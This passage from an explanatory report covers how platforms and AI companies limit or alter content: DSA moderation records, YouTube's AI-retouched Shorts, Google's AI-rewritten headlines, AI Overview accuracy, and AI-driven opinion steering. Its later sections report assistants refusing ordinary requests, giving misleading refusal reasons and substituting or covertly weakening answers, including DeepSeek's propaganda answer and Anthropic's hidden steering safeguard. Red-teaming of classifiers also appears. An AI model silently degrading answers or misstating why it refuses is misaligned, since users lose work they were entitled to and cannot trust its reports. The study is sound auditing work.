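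Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get platform data. Those who are independent of commercial interests and can keep data secure may ask for data that is already public. To see internal data, researchers need "vetted" status from a national regulator, for which they must be affiliated with a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern the risks that large platforms create in the EU or the measures they take against them. A check for missing statements might qualify if the researcher ties it to such a risk, for example the effect of wrongful removals on freedom of expression.

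There is little evidence that the internal route works. X stated that no case arose under the route's provisions during the period BDO audited. The Commission has since adopted detailed rules and opened a portal for applications. KPMG found no negative audit conclusions on Article 40, but the auditors had tested little, partly because of open investigations.

The European Commission's December 2025 fine against X covered its duty to give researchers access to public data. In response, X promised to give eligible researchers free access, screen applications faster and stop using its terms to forbid them from collecting public data with software. An outside auditor will check the changes. The Commission approved the plan on 15 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although the board of national regulators had found it inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy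 DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027, so researchers can't yet judge the result.

### Mistakes, exemptions and missing records

Some mismatches have innocent explanations. A platform that closes an account with 200 posts could count one action or 201, and the team that writes its report may count differently from the engineers who file its statements. The researchers suspect that X has separate teams for these tasks, since its report is among the best of the eight and its database records are the worst.

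The exemption for commercial spam could matter even more, because a platform that removes spam without sending a statement may still count the removal in its report. The 2026 comparison did not test this. In X's 2023 report, about 1.89 million of the 2.05 million actions were against accounts for spam and manipulation. X filed more statements than the remaining 160,000 or so actions, though over a longer period. The difference in totals is therefore weak evidence that X left decisions out.

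The types of content are stronger evidence. In the same report, X listed about 25,500 actions over violent speech and 12,100 over abuse and harassment in 54 days. Yet fewer than 1,000 of the statements it filed over 100 days concerned anything other than synthetic media. X either failed to file tens of thousands of decisions or described them wrongly, and the spam exemption does not excuse either failure.

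Privacy explains fewer of the problems in platforms' records than platforms suggest. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google attributed possible overcounting to privacy limits on tracking people across devices, but its figures are for signed-in users, whom it can recognise on any device. Privacy is an even weaker reason for not filing a statement, because the public database contains no personal data.

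YouTube's 29.95 million actions are harder to judge because many may be spam comments, which would need no statement, and an auditor can't tell without a breakdown. LinkedIn filed 0.18 million statements of all kinds against 4.01 million own-initiative actions, and the same question applies there. Facebook's and Instagram's labels look more like a convenient reading of "automated" than an attempt to hide decisions, because their totals agree.

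A breach with an innocent cause is still unlawful, and the Commission can fine platforms for negligence as well as intent. But as of August 2025, the ten provisions in its proceedings against X did not include Article 17 or 24(5). At a workshop on 2 December 2026, platforms and national regulators discussed poor data and inconsistencies between the database and the reports, and promised to cooperate, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission could start by asking YouTube how many of the 29.95 million actions were against spam, and how many of the users affected by the other actions received a statement of reasons.

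## Platforms that rewrite other people's content with AI

An edited post, like the softened recall comment, leaves no gap for readers to notice. It keeps its likes and still gets replies, so its author doesn't see the sudden drop in responses that would alert the author of a hidden post. Even if she finds a difference from her original, it doesn't prove much, because platforms process nearly every upload for ordinary reasons, such as compressing a video for slow connections.

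### YouTube's retouched Shorts

In June 2025, viewers of Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, began to notice faces and hair that looked too neat to be real, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using "machine learning" to tweak creators' Shorts*. Creases in clothes looked sharper, skin looked smoother or more textured, and ears sometimes warped. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users' Videos Without Their Consent* (2025), citing a BBC report, says these changes were hard to spot without a side-by-side comparison. In August, the musician Rhett Shull, who has about 750,000 subscribers, compared one of his YouTube videos with the same video on Instagram and found that the YouTube version made his face look like an oil painting.

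YouTube had not told the creators or their viewers about the changes. After Shull's video spread, YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, confirmed an experiment on selected Shorts that used "traditional machine learning technology" to remove blur and noise, much as a smartphone does while recording. A spokeswoman said YouTube had not used generative AI. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the BBC that YouTube was using the term "machine learning" to obscure its use of AI, since machine learning is a branch of AI.

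Shull's complaint holds whichever term is right. He said that if he had seen one of the altered Shorts from the comedy duo Rhett & Link, he would have assumed they had generated it with AI. Viewers who reach that conclusion will blame the creator, who may not know anything has changed.

Social Media Today reported that by 27 August YouTube was working on an opt-out. YouTube then extended the processing to more videos, announcing in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* that AI would automatically raise the resolution of videos uploaded below 1080p, a common high-definition standard. It promised to keep the original files and label the enhanced version in the player's settings.

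YouTube's current rules, set out in *Video & audio quality enhancements*, allow it to adjust a video's colour, sharpness, resolution and sound without asking. Creators can switch this off for their whole channel, but only on a computer and only for future uploads. Viewers can choose the original resolution in the quality menu. YouTube doesn't promise to tell creators when it enhances a particular video, so a creator who has never opened the advanced settings may know as little as Shull did in June 2025.

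YouTube has stricter disclosure rules for creators' use of AI than for its own. Creators must disclose realistic AI content, and since May 2026 YouTube has added the label itself when its systems detect such content and the creator hasn't declared it. The label appears directly below a long video or on top of a Short, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. YouTube discloses its own upscaling in a menu instead.

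### Google's rewritten headlines

Google Discover is a feed of articles in Google's phone app. In December 2025 The Verge reported that Google was testing AI-written headlines there, and in January 2026 Google made them a regular feature. According to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), one of them read "US reverses foreign drone ban" above a link to a PCMag article that reported the opposite. Google says the AI-written lines are titles for "trending topics", but CJR found that they look like headlines and often link to a single story.

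In March 2026 The Verge's journalists found that Google was also replacing their headlines in ordinary search results. Google had turned a wry headline about Microsoft's rebranding of its Copilot assistant into "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". In another article, a reporter described how an AI tool that promised to help people cheat on everything had failed to help at all. Google cut that headline to the tool's slogan and the words "AI tool". Heise's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) points out that this made a clear criticism sound more like marketing.

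Shopifreaks' *Google tests AI-generated headlines in search results* (2026), a newsletter that relays The Verge's reporting, reports that the journalists saw no indication that Google had changed anything. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Google’s AI Is Rewriting Headlines*, Google called the test "small and narrow" and said it was not yet approved for a fuller launch. It said it wanted titles that better matched what people had searched for. It later told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out, but would run similar experiments. Google also said that any launch would not use a generative model, which would do little for publishers if other software still rewrote their headlines.

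Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, from June 2026, describes a switch that lets publishers remove a site from AI Overviews (the summaries above many search results), AI Mode (Google's chatbot-style search) and AI Overviews in Discover. A site that opts out gets no traffic from those features, though Google promises not to lower its ordinary ranking. The announcement doesn't mention AI-written headlines, so the switch may not cover them.

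UK regulators require Google to let sites opt out of its AI search features, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* reports that the option took effect for British sites on 17 June and that sites are included by default. The worldwide rollout ends on 31 August, according to *Google's generative AI search control* by the web agency Something Inc.

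### How often AI Overviews go beyond their sources

An AI Overview cites the pages it draws on, so researchers can check its claims against them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this on a large scale in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software entered 55,393 trending queries into Google from a US location. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%), and for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions.

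A language model split the overviews into 98,020 single factual claims, compared each one with the full text of the cited pages, and gave it one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction | 2.7% |
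| Omitted | Nothing on the point | 7.0% |

The last three add up to 11%. One overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. About 42% of overviews had no unsupported claims, and in 2.7% more than half the claims lacked support.

Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with only two, both of which were errors in Google's favor. The larger problem is that the software couldn't read cited pages on social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5.3%. Weather queries also inflated the figure, because forecast pages had often changed by the time the software read them. The true share is therefore probably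 between 5% and 11%.

These percentages are not error rates, because a claim can be true even if no cited page contains it, and an overview can accurately repeat a page that is wrong. CJR cites a *New York Times* report that one in ten answers in AI Overviews was incorrect, but that figure counts false answers, so the similar numbers don't confirm each other.

Xu and colleagues also didn't measure what overviews leave out. Suppose an overview of the regulator's recall announcement read, "The regulator has recalled some blood-pressure tablets because of contamination." The announcement supports every word, so the overview would get a perfect score, but without the batch number readers couldn't tell whether their box was affected. Health overviews scored best, with 94.8% of claims supported. That is reassuring about invented claims, but it doesn't show how often overviews omit warnings.

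### Small shifts that add up

Some platforms offer to rewrite a post before its author publishes it. LinkedIn had such a feature for more than two years and dropped it in 2026. The author sees the new version and can refuse it, but the changes may still push many people's posts in the same direction.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, 2026) tested nine language models on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and atheism. They asked the models either to write a post from someone's argument or to improve an existing post, and told them to preserve its voice and meaning. Separate software then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The shift in opinion is the score of the model's text minus the score of the original.

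All the models moved posts in a consistent direction on most topics. Google's Gemma, for example, made posts about atheism less favourable and posts on every other topic more favourable. The researchers kept only rewrites that stayed on the same side as the original, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view. The shifts are therefore changes of emphasis, which an author could easily mistake for better writing.

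To estimate what this might do to public opinion, the researchers used a standard model of social influence. At each step, everyone updates their opinion:

new opinion = s × (starting opinion) + (1 − s) × (average opinion in friends' posts)

Here s is stubbornness, between 0 and 1. AI enters the model by changing the opinions in friends' posts.

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, s (the weight people give their initial opinion) is 0.3 for everyone, and friends influence each other equally. An AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. In the first round the average post expresses 0.44, so the average opinion becomes 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428. People then write their next posts from their new opinions, and the AI moves those posts too. The average opinion settles at about 0.476, a rise of 0.076, which is nearly twice the 0.04 that the AI added to the first posts.

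In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of whom let Gemma edit everything they posted, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of the first round of edits. This number depends heavily on the assumptions that people who use the AI accept all of its edits and that their friends take the edited words at face value. No experiment on an actual platform has tested either assumption. The finding that models shift the opinions expressed in posts even when told not to is firmer, although it also relies on software to score opinions.

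A platform can also influence how people read a post without changing it. On X, the "Explain this post" button asks the AI model Grok for context. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published instructions for this feature on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's statements supported the post's view 35% of the time when the post favoured abortion rights and more than half the time when it opposed them. The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time. Without the one that tells Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered a single topic, so the result may not hold for other posts. Outsiders could trace the bias to one instruction only because X publishes its instructions.

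### What a platform could leave behind

| Trace | Who sees it | What it tells them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Readers | Software changed something | Not what changed |
| Link to the original | Readers who open it | What the author published | Republishes anything the platform wanted to hide |
| Comparison of versions | Readers or the author | Exactly what changed | Impractical for many small changes to a video |
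| Notice | The author | That her work changed, in time to object | Readers learn nothing |
| Signed provenance data | Anyone whose software reads it | Who signed the file and which changes they recorded | Easy to strip |

For a sharpened video, a platform could provide most of these at little risk, because the original is harmless. The softened recall comment is harder, because if the platform believed that the woman's claim was dangerous, it would not want to link to her original words. In that case it should remove the comment and leave a placeholder. Publishing its own text under her name would be worse, because she would have to answer for words she did not write.

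None of these traces reveals a slant that is spread over thousands of posts. An author who compares her original post with the rewrite sees only one change of tone. To find the pattern, an auditor needs a large sample of originals and rewrites, and only the platform has both.

### Signed provenance data

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for records that travel inside a file. In outline, it works like this:

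1. A camera or editing program calculates a hash of the image or video, a short code that will come out differently if anyone alters the file.
2. The program writes a record containing the hash and what it did, such as "created by this camera" or "generated by AI".
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.
4. If another program edits the file, it calculates a new hash and signs a new record that refers to the old one.
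5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If the hashes don't match, someone has changed the file since the last signature.

If Shull had uploaded a signed video, YouTube's smoothing would have meant that the video no longer matched its signature. YouTube could have fixed this by adding a signed entry for its own edit, and viewers could then have seen that YouTube, not Shull, had altered his face.

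The record is easy to lose. Many websites and apps discard it when they compress a file, and a screenshot never contains it. A file that has lost its record looks the same as one that never had one, so a missing record proves nothing. Some companies therefore also hide a watermark in the image, which software can use to look up the record in a database. The watermark survives ordinary compression better, but heavy editing can damage it, and somebody has to keep the database running.

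A valid signature shows who is responsible for a record of changes, but it doesn't make the record complete or true, since the signer decides which changes to list.

YouTube already prevents uploaders from removing the AI label if a file's C2PA record marks it as entirely AI-generated. But if an uploader strips the record before uploading, YouTube has to rely on its detection software, which the uploader can usually overrule.

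### Do people notice and understand AI labels?

A label helps only if people see it. YouTube said it moved its label to a more prominent position so that viewers would get the context at a glance. On 20 October 2026, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) showed summaries of films and TV programmes that had the "AI Overview" label on phones but not on computers. Schwartz suspected a bug. While the label is missing, people using a computer have no easy way to know that software wrote the text.

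People who notice a label may read too much into it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with news headlines in a 2024 experiment in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. This was because they assumed AI had written the headlines without any human supervision.

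A bare "AI" label on a sharpened video could therefore cause the misunderstanding that Shull feared, with the platform's authority behind it. "YouTube sharpened this video" would be better because viewers would know who changed the video and how little. A rewritten headline could carry the line "Title written by Google's AI", so that readers don't hold the newspaper responsible for it. Nobody seems to have tested labels that name the platform as the editor, but platforms that run thousands of live experiments could easily do so.

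### What EU law requires

YouTube didn't restrict the Shorts it sharpened or accuse their creators of breaking a rule, so Article 17 of the DSA didn't require it to send them a statement of reasons. Google didn't have to send one for its new headlines either, since they leave the article unchanged. The University of Sydney's *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* concludes that altering videos without consent or disclosure is probably within YouTube's legal rights.

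The softened recall comment is a closer case. The platform would have acted under its misinformation rule, and the sentence with the batch number would be gone, so the woman could argue that the platform had removed part of her content. That seems the better reading, since a platform could otherwise avoid explaining a removal by replacing the removed text with something harmless. But Article 17 doesn't mention edits, and a court might reject the argument.

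The EU's AI Act deals with AI-generated material more directly. Its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains two relevant duties:

- Companies that provide AI systems must mark the text, images, audio and video these systems generate or manipulate in a form that other software can detect. The 2026 amendments gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Those who use AI must tell the public about deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

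The duty to mark content doesn't apply to standard editing that doesn't substantially alter the material or its meaning. YouTube could reasonably rely on this exception for noise reduction, but less easily for a tool that warps an ear. A retouched video of a real musician playing a real song is unlikely to count as a deepfake.

AI-written headlines seem to fit the second duty better. A headline about a US drone ban concerns a matter of public interest, and if nobody at Google checks it before publication, the exception for human review doesn't apply. Many people read only the headline, so Google would have a weak argument if it replied that a headline just guides people to an article and isn't itself meant to inform them. Tsirtsis and colleagues think platforms will rarely fall under this duty, but accept that it may apply when a platform itself informs the public.

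Article 50 would do little about the opinion shifts the researchers measured. Someone who uses AI to polish a private post doesn't have to disclose it, because the duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. The company behind the model would have to mark the text, but copying or retyping the text usually removes the marks. The researchers also doubt that regulators would treat a slight lean in millions of posts as a systemic risk, a large-scale harm that the biggest platforms and AI developers must assess and reduce.

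Article 50 also protects only the people who see the content. Even if Google labels every AI-written headline for readers in the EU, it doesn't have to tell the journalists whose headlines it replaced.

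## AI assistants that withhold or weaken their answers

A user of an AI assistant has no original to compare an answer with, so she learns that the company held something back only if the company tells her or the answer shows signs of it.

Suppose a man who takes blood-pressure tablets asks an assistant whether the regulator has recalled batch 4471, and the company's software treats the question as risky. The software can limit the answer he gets in several ways.

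| What the software does | What he sees | What he can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | "I can't help with that" | He has no answer and should ask a pharmacist |
| Switches to a weaker model and tells him | An answer, with the model's name | A better answer may exist |
| Leaves part out | A shorter answer, perhaps with a note | With a note, what to look up elsewhere; without one, very little |
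| Substitutes other content | A fluent answer, perhaps about how regulators inspect factories | Very little, unless he already knows the facts |
| Weakens the answer secretly | An ordinary, mediocre answer | Nothing about this answer; if he knows the practice exists, he may doubt every weak answer |

A refusal is annoying but at least sends him to someone else. A vague reassurance may persuade him to take the next tablet.

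### What auditors found in 2025 models

A limited answer is easier to spot when researchers know the complete answer in advance. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, therefore asked language models to repeat text. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, put "repeat after me" in front of each page, and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran the test about every two weeks in the summer of 2025.

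GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% on topics heavily censored on the Chinese web.

These rates count only open refusals. Dai and colleagues also found answers that looked cooperative but did not do what they had asked, which they left out partly because identifying them meant reading hundreds of responses by hand. DeepSeek responded to a text about Taiwan with one that described the island as an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered to repeat a page without its graphic parts. Some models agreed to repeat a whole page, then stopped partway and asked whether to continue.

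They call these strategies deceptive, which seems too harsh for some of them. Someone who reads an offer to leave out the graphic parts knows what will be missing. The Taiwan answer is more troubling, because a person who had not just supplied the original would have no reason to suspect a change.

The researchers also sent GPT-4.1 the Wikipedia page on abortion 100 times. It refused openly 88 times and avoided the task without saying so the other 12 times. It had previously repeated a page on anti-abortion movements, but refused to do so in 75 of 100 new attempts. A single refusal or success is therefore weak evidence of a company's rules.

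The reasons that models give for refusing can also mislead. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, including one for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Without the refusals that cited length, the refusal rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Most of the improvement between the two models may therefore be in handling long texts, or in handling sensitive ones if length was not the real reason. The stated reasons are not enough to tell which.

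The researchers also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had only about ten pages, so this was roughly four more refusals, which could be due to a policy change, another update or chance.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions in another way. The model they tested, DeepSeek-R1, shows its reasoning before its answer, so they could check what it dropped between the two. They took 646 topics from an archive of material censored in China and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each one. Only 12 prompts produced an error message or a blank reply. For the others, the researchers calculated:

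relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) ÷ (topic words in the reasoning)

If the reasoning contains all three words of the topic "factory fire compensation" and the answer contains only "compensation", the score is 33. For 72 topics, about 11%, the score was 0, meaning the model used words from the topic in its reasoning but none of them in its answer. This was six times as common as an outright refusal, and it never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

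A score of 0 is only a rough sign of suppression. A model can score 0 while discussing a topic in other words, and an answer that names the topic and then repeats a government slogan scores well. The researchers therefore had another DeepSeek model, V3, write answers from R1's reasoning and compared them with R1's own. R1's answers referred less often to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation, and sometimes contained more language in line with state propaganda. V3 comes from the same company and may avoid the same subjects, so this comparison could miss some omissions.

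DeepSeek and OpenAI have both released newer models since these tests, so the rates may no longer hold. The methods still work, but the man with the tablets can't use either one. The first requires the full text of the right answer, which he doesn't have, and the second requires the model's reasoning, which the company doesn't let him see.

### Sources that drop out of generated answers

An AI search engine can also leave out a source. The law article *Great Disappearance Acts*, by Friedmann, describes how such systems typically work:

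1. The software turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares this vector with the vectors of stored documents and retrieves the closest passages.
3. It filters out passages that seem less relevant.
4. A language model writes one answer from the rest.

A page can drop out at the second or third step. It can also shape the answer without getting any visitors, because people who read the answer often don't follow the links. If the software doesn't retrieve the regulator's announcement, the man may read that there is no known recall. He might find the announcement by scrolling down an ordinary results page, but a single answer doesn't show which pages the software rejected.

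When an AI answer leaves out a website, the site's owner sees only a fall in visits. Friedmann cites one estimate that ten large technology publications lost between 30% and 90% of their traffic from Google, and another that people worldwide clicked through to sites 15% less over a year. These figures don't measure whether answers left a site out, and changes in Google's ranking affect them too. One site owner Friedmann cites reported losing 90% of search traffic in a day after a ranking update in March 2024, two months before Google introduced AI Overviews to American searches in general.

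Friedmann considers the loss of traffic from generative search unintentional, at least at first sight, and shadowbanning intentional. That difference matters for blame, but the site owner is equally uninformed either way. To measure the disappearance of sites from answers, researchers could ask a search engine the same questions every week and record which sites it stopped citing.

### ChatGPT's change of model in sensitive chats

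In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would move some conversations to a different model when its software detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the person had chosen. Later that month, users who had picked GPT-4o complained that the tone of its replies changed in the middle of a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said on X that switching happened message by message and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

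OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but users would think to ask about a switch only if they already suspected one. There is a decent argument for discretion, since telling users that software has classified them as distressed could make things worse. OpenAI could avoid that by printing the model's name in small type under every reply, without giving a reason.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

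Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but with extra safeguards. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and estimated that it would affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

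The announcement did not mention a fourth safeguard, which covered work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic described that one in the system card, a 319-page safety document. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the passage on his blog the next day. Unlike the other safeguards, this one would "not be visible to the user", and no other model would take over. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness by methods such as these:

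- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of adjustments to the model

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as writing that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". A user would therefore have seen a normal, willing reply.

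Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations may not have been negligible. The safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of their requests if they used Fable as much as the average customer, or about 3% if they used it ten times as much.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* are among the news reports that described the hidden safeguard as a secret switch to a weaker model. The original passage ruled this out. The mistake understates the problem, because Opus 4.8 would have given its normal answer, whereas Anthropic planned to make Fable's answers less effective.

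Anthropic gave different reasons for the limit than for hiding it. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company says it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how serious this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the limit helped protect the lead of the US and its allies in chips and the software that runs on them.

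Anthropic hid the limit for a more practical reason. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard must be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model quickly.

Critics responded within hours. In her Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Sharon Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calling it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". She also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Ball also called the covert approach "shockingly hostile".

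Other critics objected mainly to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Notifying users does not address these objections. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the limit but had made a serious mistake in hiding it.

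Anthropic backed down on 10 June and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limit but promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, as they did under the other safeguards. It also promised that developers using the model through its programming interface (API) would get a reason for each refusal.

On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and described the change in a changelog. The changelog doesn't reproduce the old wording, so anyone who wants to know what Anthropic originally planned needs a copy such as Willison's. The revised card still reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress from the version it launched.

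### Does a notice make a limit too easy to beat?

Anthropic's argument for secrecy resembles Facebook's reason for not notifying phishers. Visibility also has a drawback for innocent users. When Anthropic announced the change, its spokesperson warned Fortune that these users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

Anthropic's other safeguards suggest that a limit can be visible and still work. Its cybersecurity safeguard produces a notice, and criminals have a strong financial motive to defeat it. Yet Anthropic reported at launch that outsiders invited to attack its classifiers had found no universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past them) in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic made the classifiers hard to defeat partly by making them cautious, so they also catch harmless requests.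 Avoiding secrecy therefore meant using a safeguard that took longer to build and annoyed more people.

Hiding the safeguard spares some users annoyance, but anyone it flags gets worse help without knowing it. Anthropic's test results give a rough idea of how much a limit can reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable triggered a safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. If Fable did as well as Mythos on its other attempts, the fallback lowered its score on the affected ones by about 18 points. The hidden safeguard worked differently and may have reduced performance by more or less than that. A user who sees a notice can check the result more carefully or use another tool. Without one, she may spend days looking for the fault in her own work.

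Secrecy also damages trust in answers that nobody has weakened. Suppose Fable gives a poor answer to one hard request in ten for ordinary reasons, and the hidden safeguard always produces a poor answer. If it affects 0.03% of a person's requests, it explains only about one in 330 of her poor answers. For an engineer with 30% of requests affected, the share is:

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.81

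About four in five of that engineer's poor answers would then be deliberate. Neither person could tell which answers were deliberately poor, and many users wouldn't know which of the two cases was closer to their own, because only Anthropic knew exactly what would trigger its classifier.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card, and without that passage there would have been no public argument about it. But readers could not learn from the card whether the safeguard had affected a particular answer. As with a ghost ban, people the classifier flagged by mistake would not have known to complain.

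A notice doesn't have to reveal much. Anthropic's API now returns a category for each refusal, which is enough for an honest developer to object or use another service. Someone probing the system can still learn from it that an attempt failed, which is a real drawback. But Anthropic accepts the same drawback for requests about biology and chemistry, where the possible harm includes weapons. It's hard to see why a limit on requests about AI development, where Anthropic calls the severity of the risk uncertain, would need more secrecy.

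### What the companies now promise

What Anthropic promises to disclose depends on how people reach the model. In its own apps, it tells users which model their request went to. Through the API, it blocks the request and returns the reason. Developers can also choose an automatic fallback, which is recorded in the response. A developer who builds a health app on Claude therefore learns about the fallback, but the app's users may not unless the developer tells them.

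Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes the same biological safeguards as in Fable 5, and cybersecurity safeguards that produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

Both companies also publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows the model to decline without giving reasons, but treats it as dishonest to pass off a watered-down answer as a full attempt. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec similarly let models openly refuse all or part of a task but barred them from delivering a worse result while pretending otherwise. The October 2026 version makes honesty and transparency one of its five main values.

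These rules cover the model's conduct, but they don't clearly cover what a company does to the model. Fable 5 could have fully followed the constitution by giving the best answer it could, while Anthropic's steering made that answer worse. ChatGPT could name the active model truthfully whenever someone asked, while most people never learned that OpenAI had switched it. To cover both cases, the company would have to promise to state with each answer which model wrote it and whether a safeguard had changed it.

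## Audit trails that an outsider can check

If an AI company promised to state with every answer whether a safeguard had changed it, an outsider testing that promise months later would depend on what the company had recorded at the time. Auditors of platforms that remove or edit comments are in the same position. They need an audit trail, a record that lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct and check the platform's decisions.

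### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes starts from four things a reader wants to do with a record: explain the decision, bound it (know how far it reaches and what nobody should conclude from it), re-derive it by repeating the steps to see whether they give the same result, and challenge it. Brandes draws ten questions from these uses. A record that left any one of them unanswered would fail at least one use.

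Brandes then applied the questions to the EU database, first to the form that platforms fill in and then to 25 real statements. The numbers in brackets come from a stricter reading that counted only findings about the particular item.

| Question | Uses that need it | Room for an answer in the EU form | Full answers in 25 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone claim about the item, and who claimed it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Partial | 7 (1) |
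| 2. Why was the claim not already settled? | Explain, bound | None | 0 |
| 3. What material did the decider use? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Full | 7 (1) |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Full | 25 |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Full | 7 (1) |
| 6. What was the result, where does it apply and for how long? | All four | Full | 25 |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | Bound | Partial | 0 |
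| 8. What must stay true for the result to hold? | Bound, challenge | None | 1 (0) |
| 9. Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive | None | 0 |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge | None | 0 |

The form therefore has room for full answers to four questions, partial answers to two and no answer to the other four. An auditor looking into the recall comment could find which rule was applied and that software made the decision. The form has no field for the most useful point, that the removal was only as good as the platform's knowledge of official guidance (question 8). It also omits the appeal route, but that matters less because the author's own copy has to include it.

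Platforms often left out even information that the form has room for. Of the 25 statements, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under the stricter reading. The one clear exception concerned a browser extension that asked for two named permissions it didn't use. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it didn't know when the user had posted the content, so it had entered the date of the decision to make the form upload.

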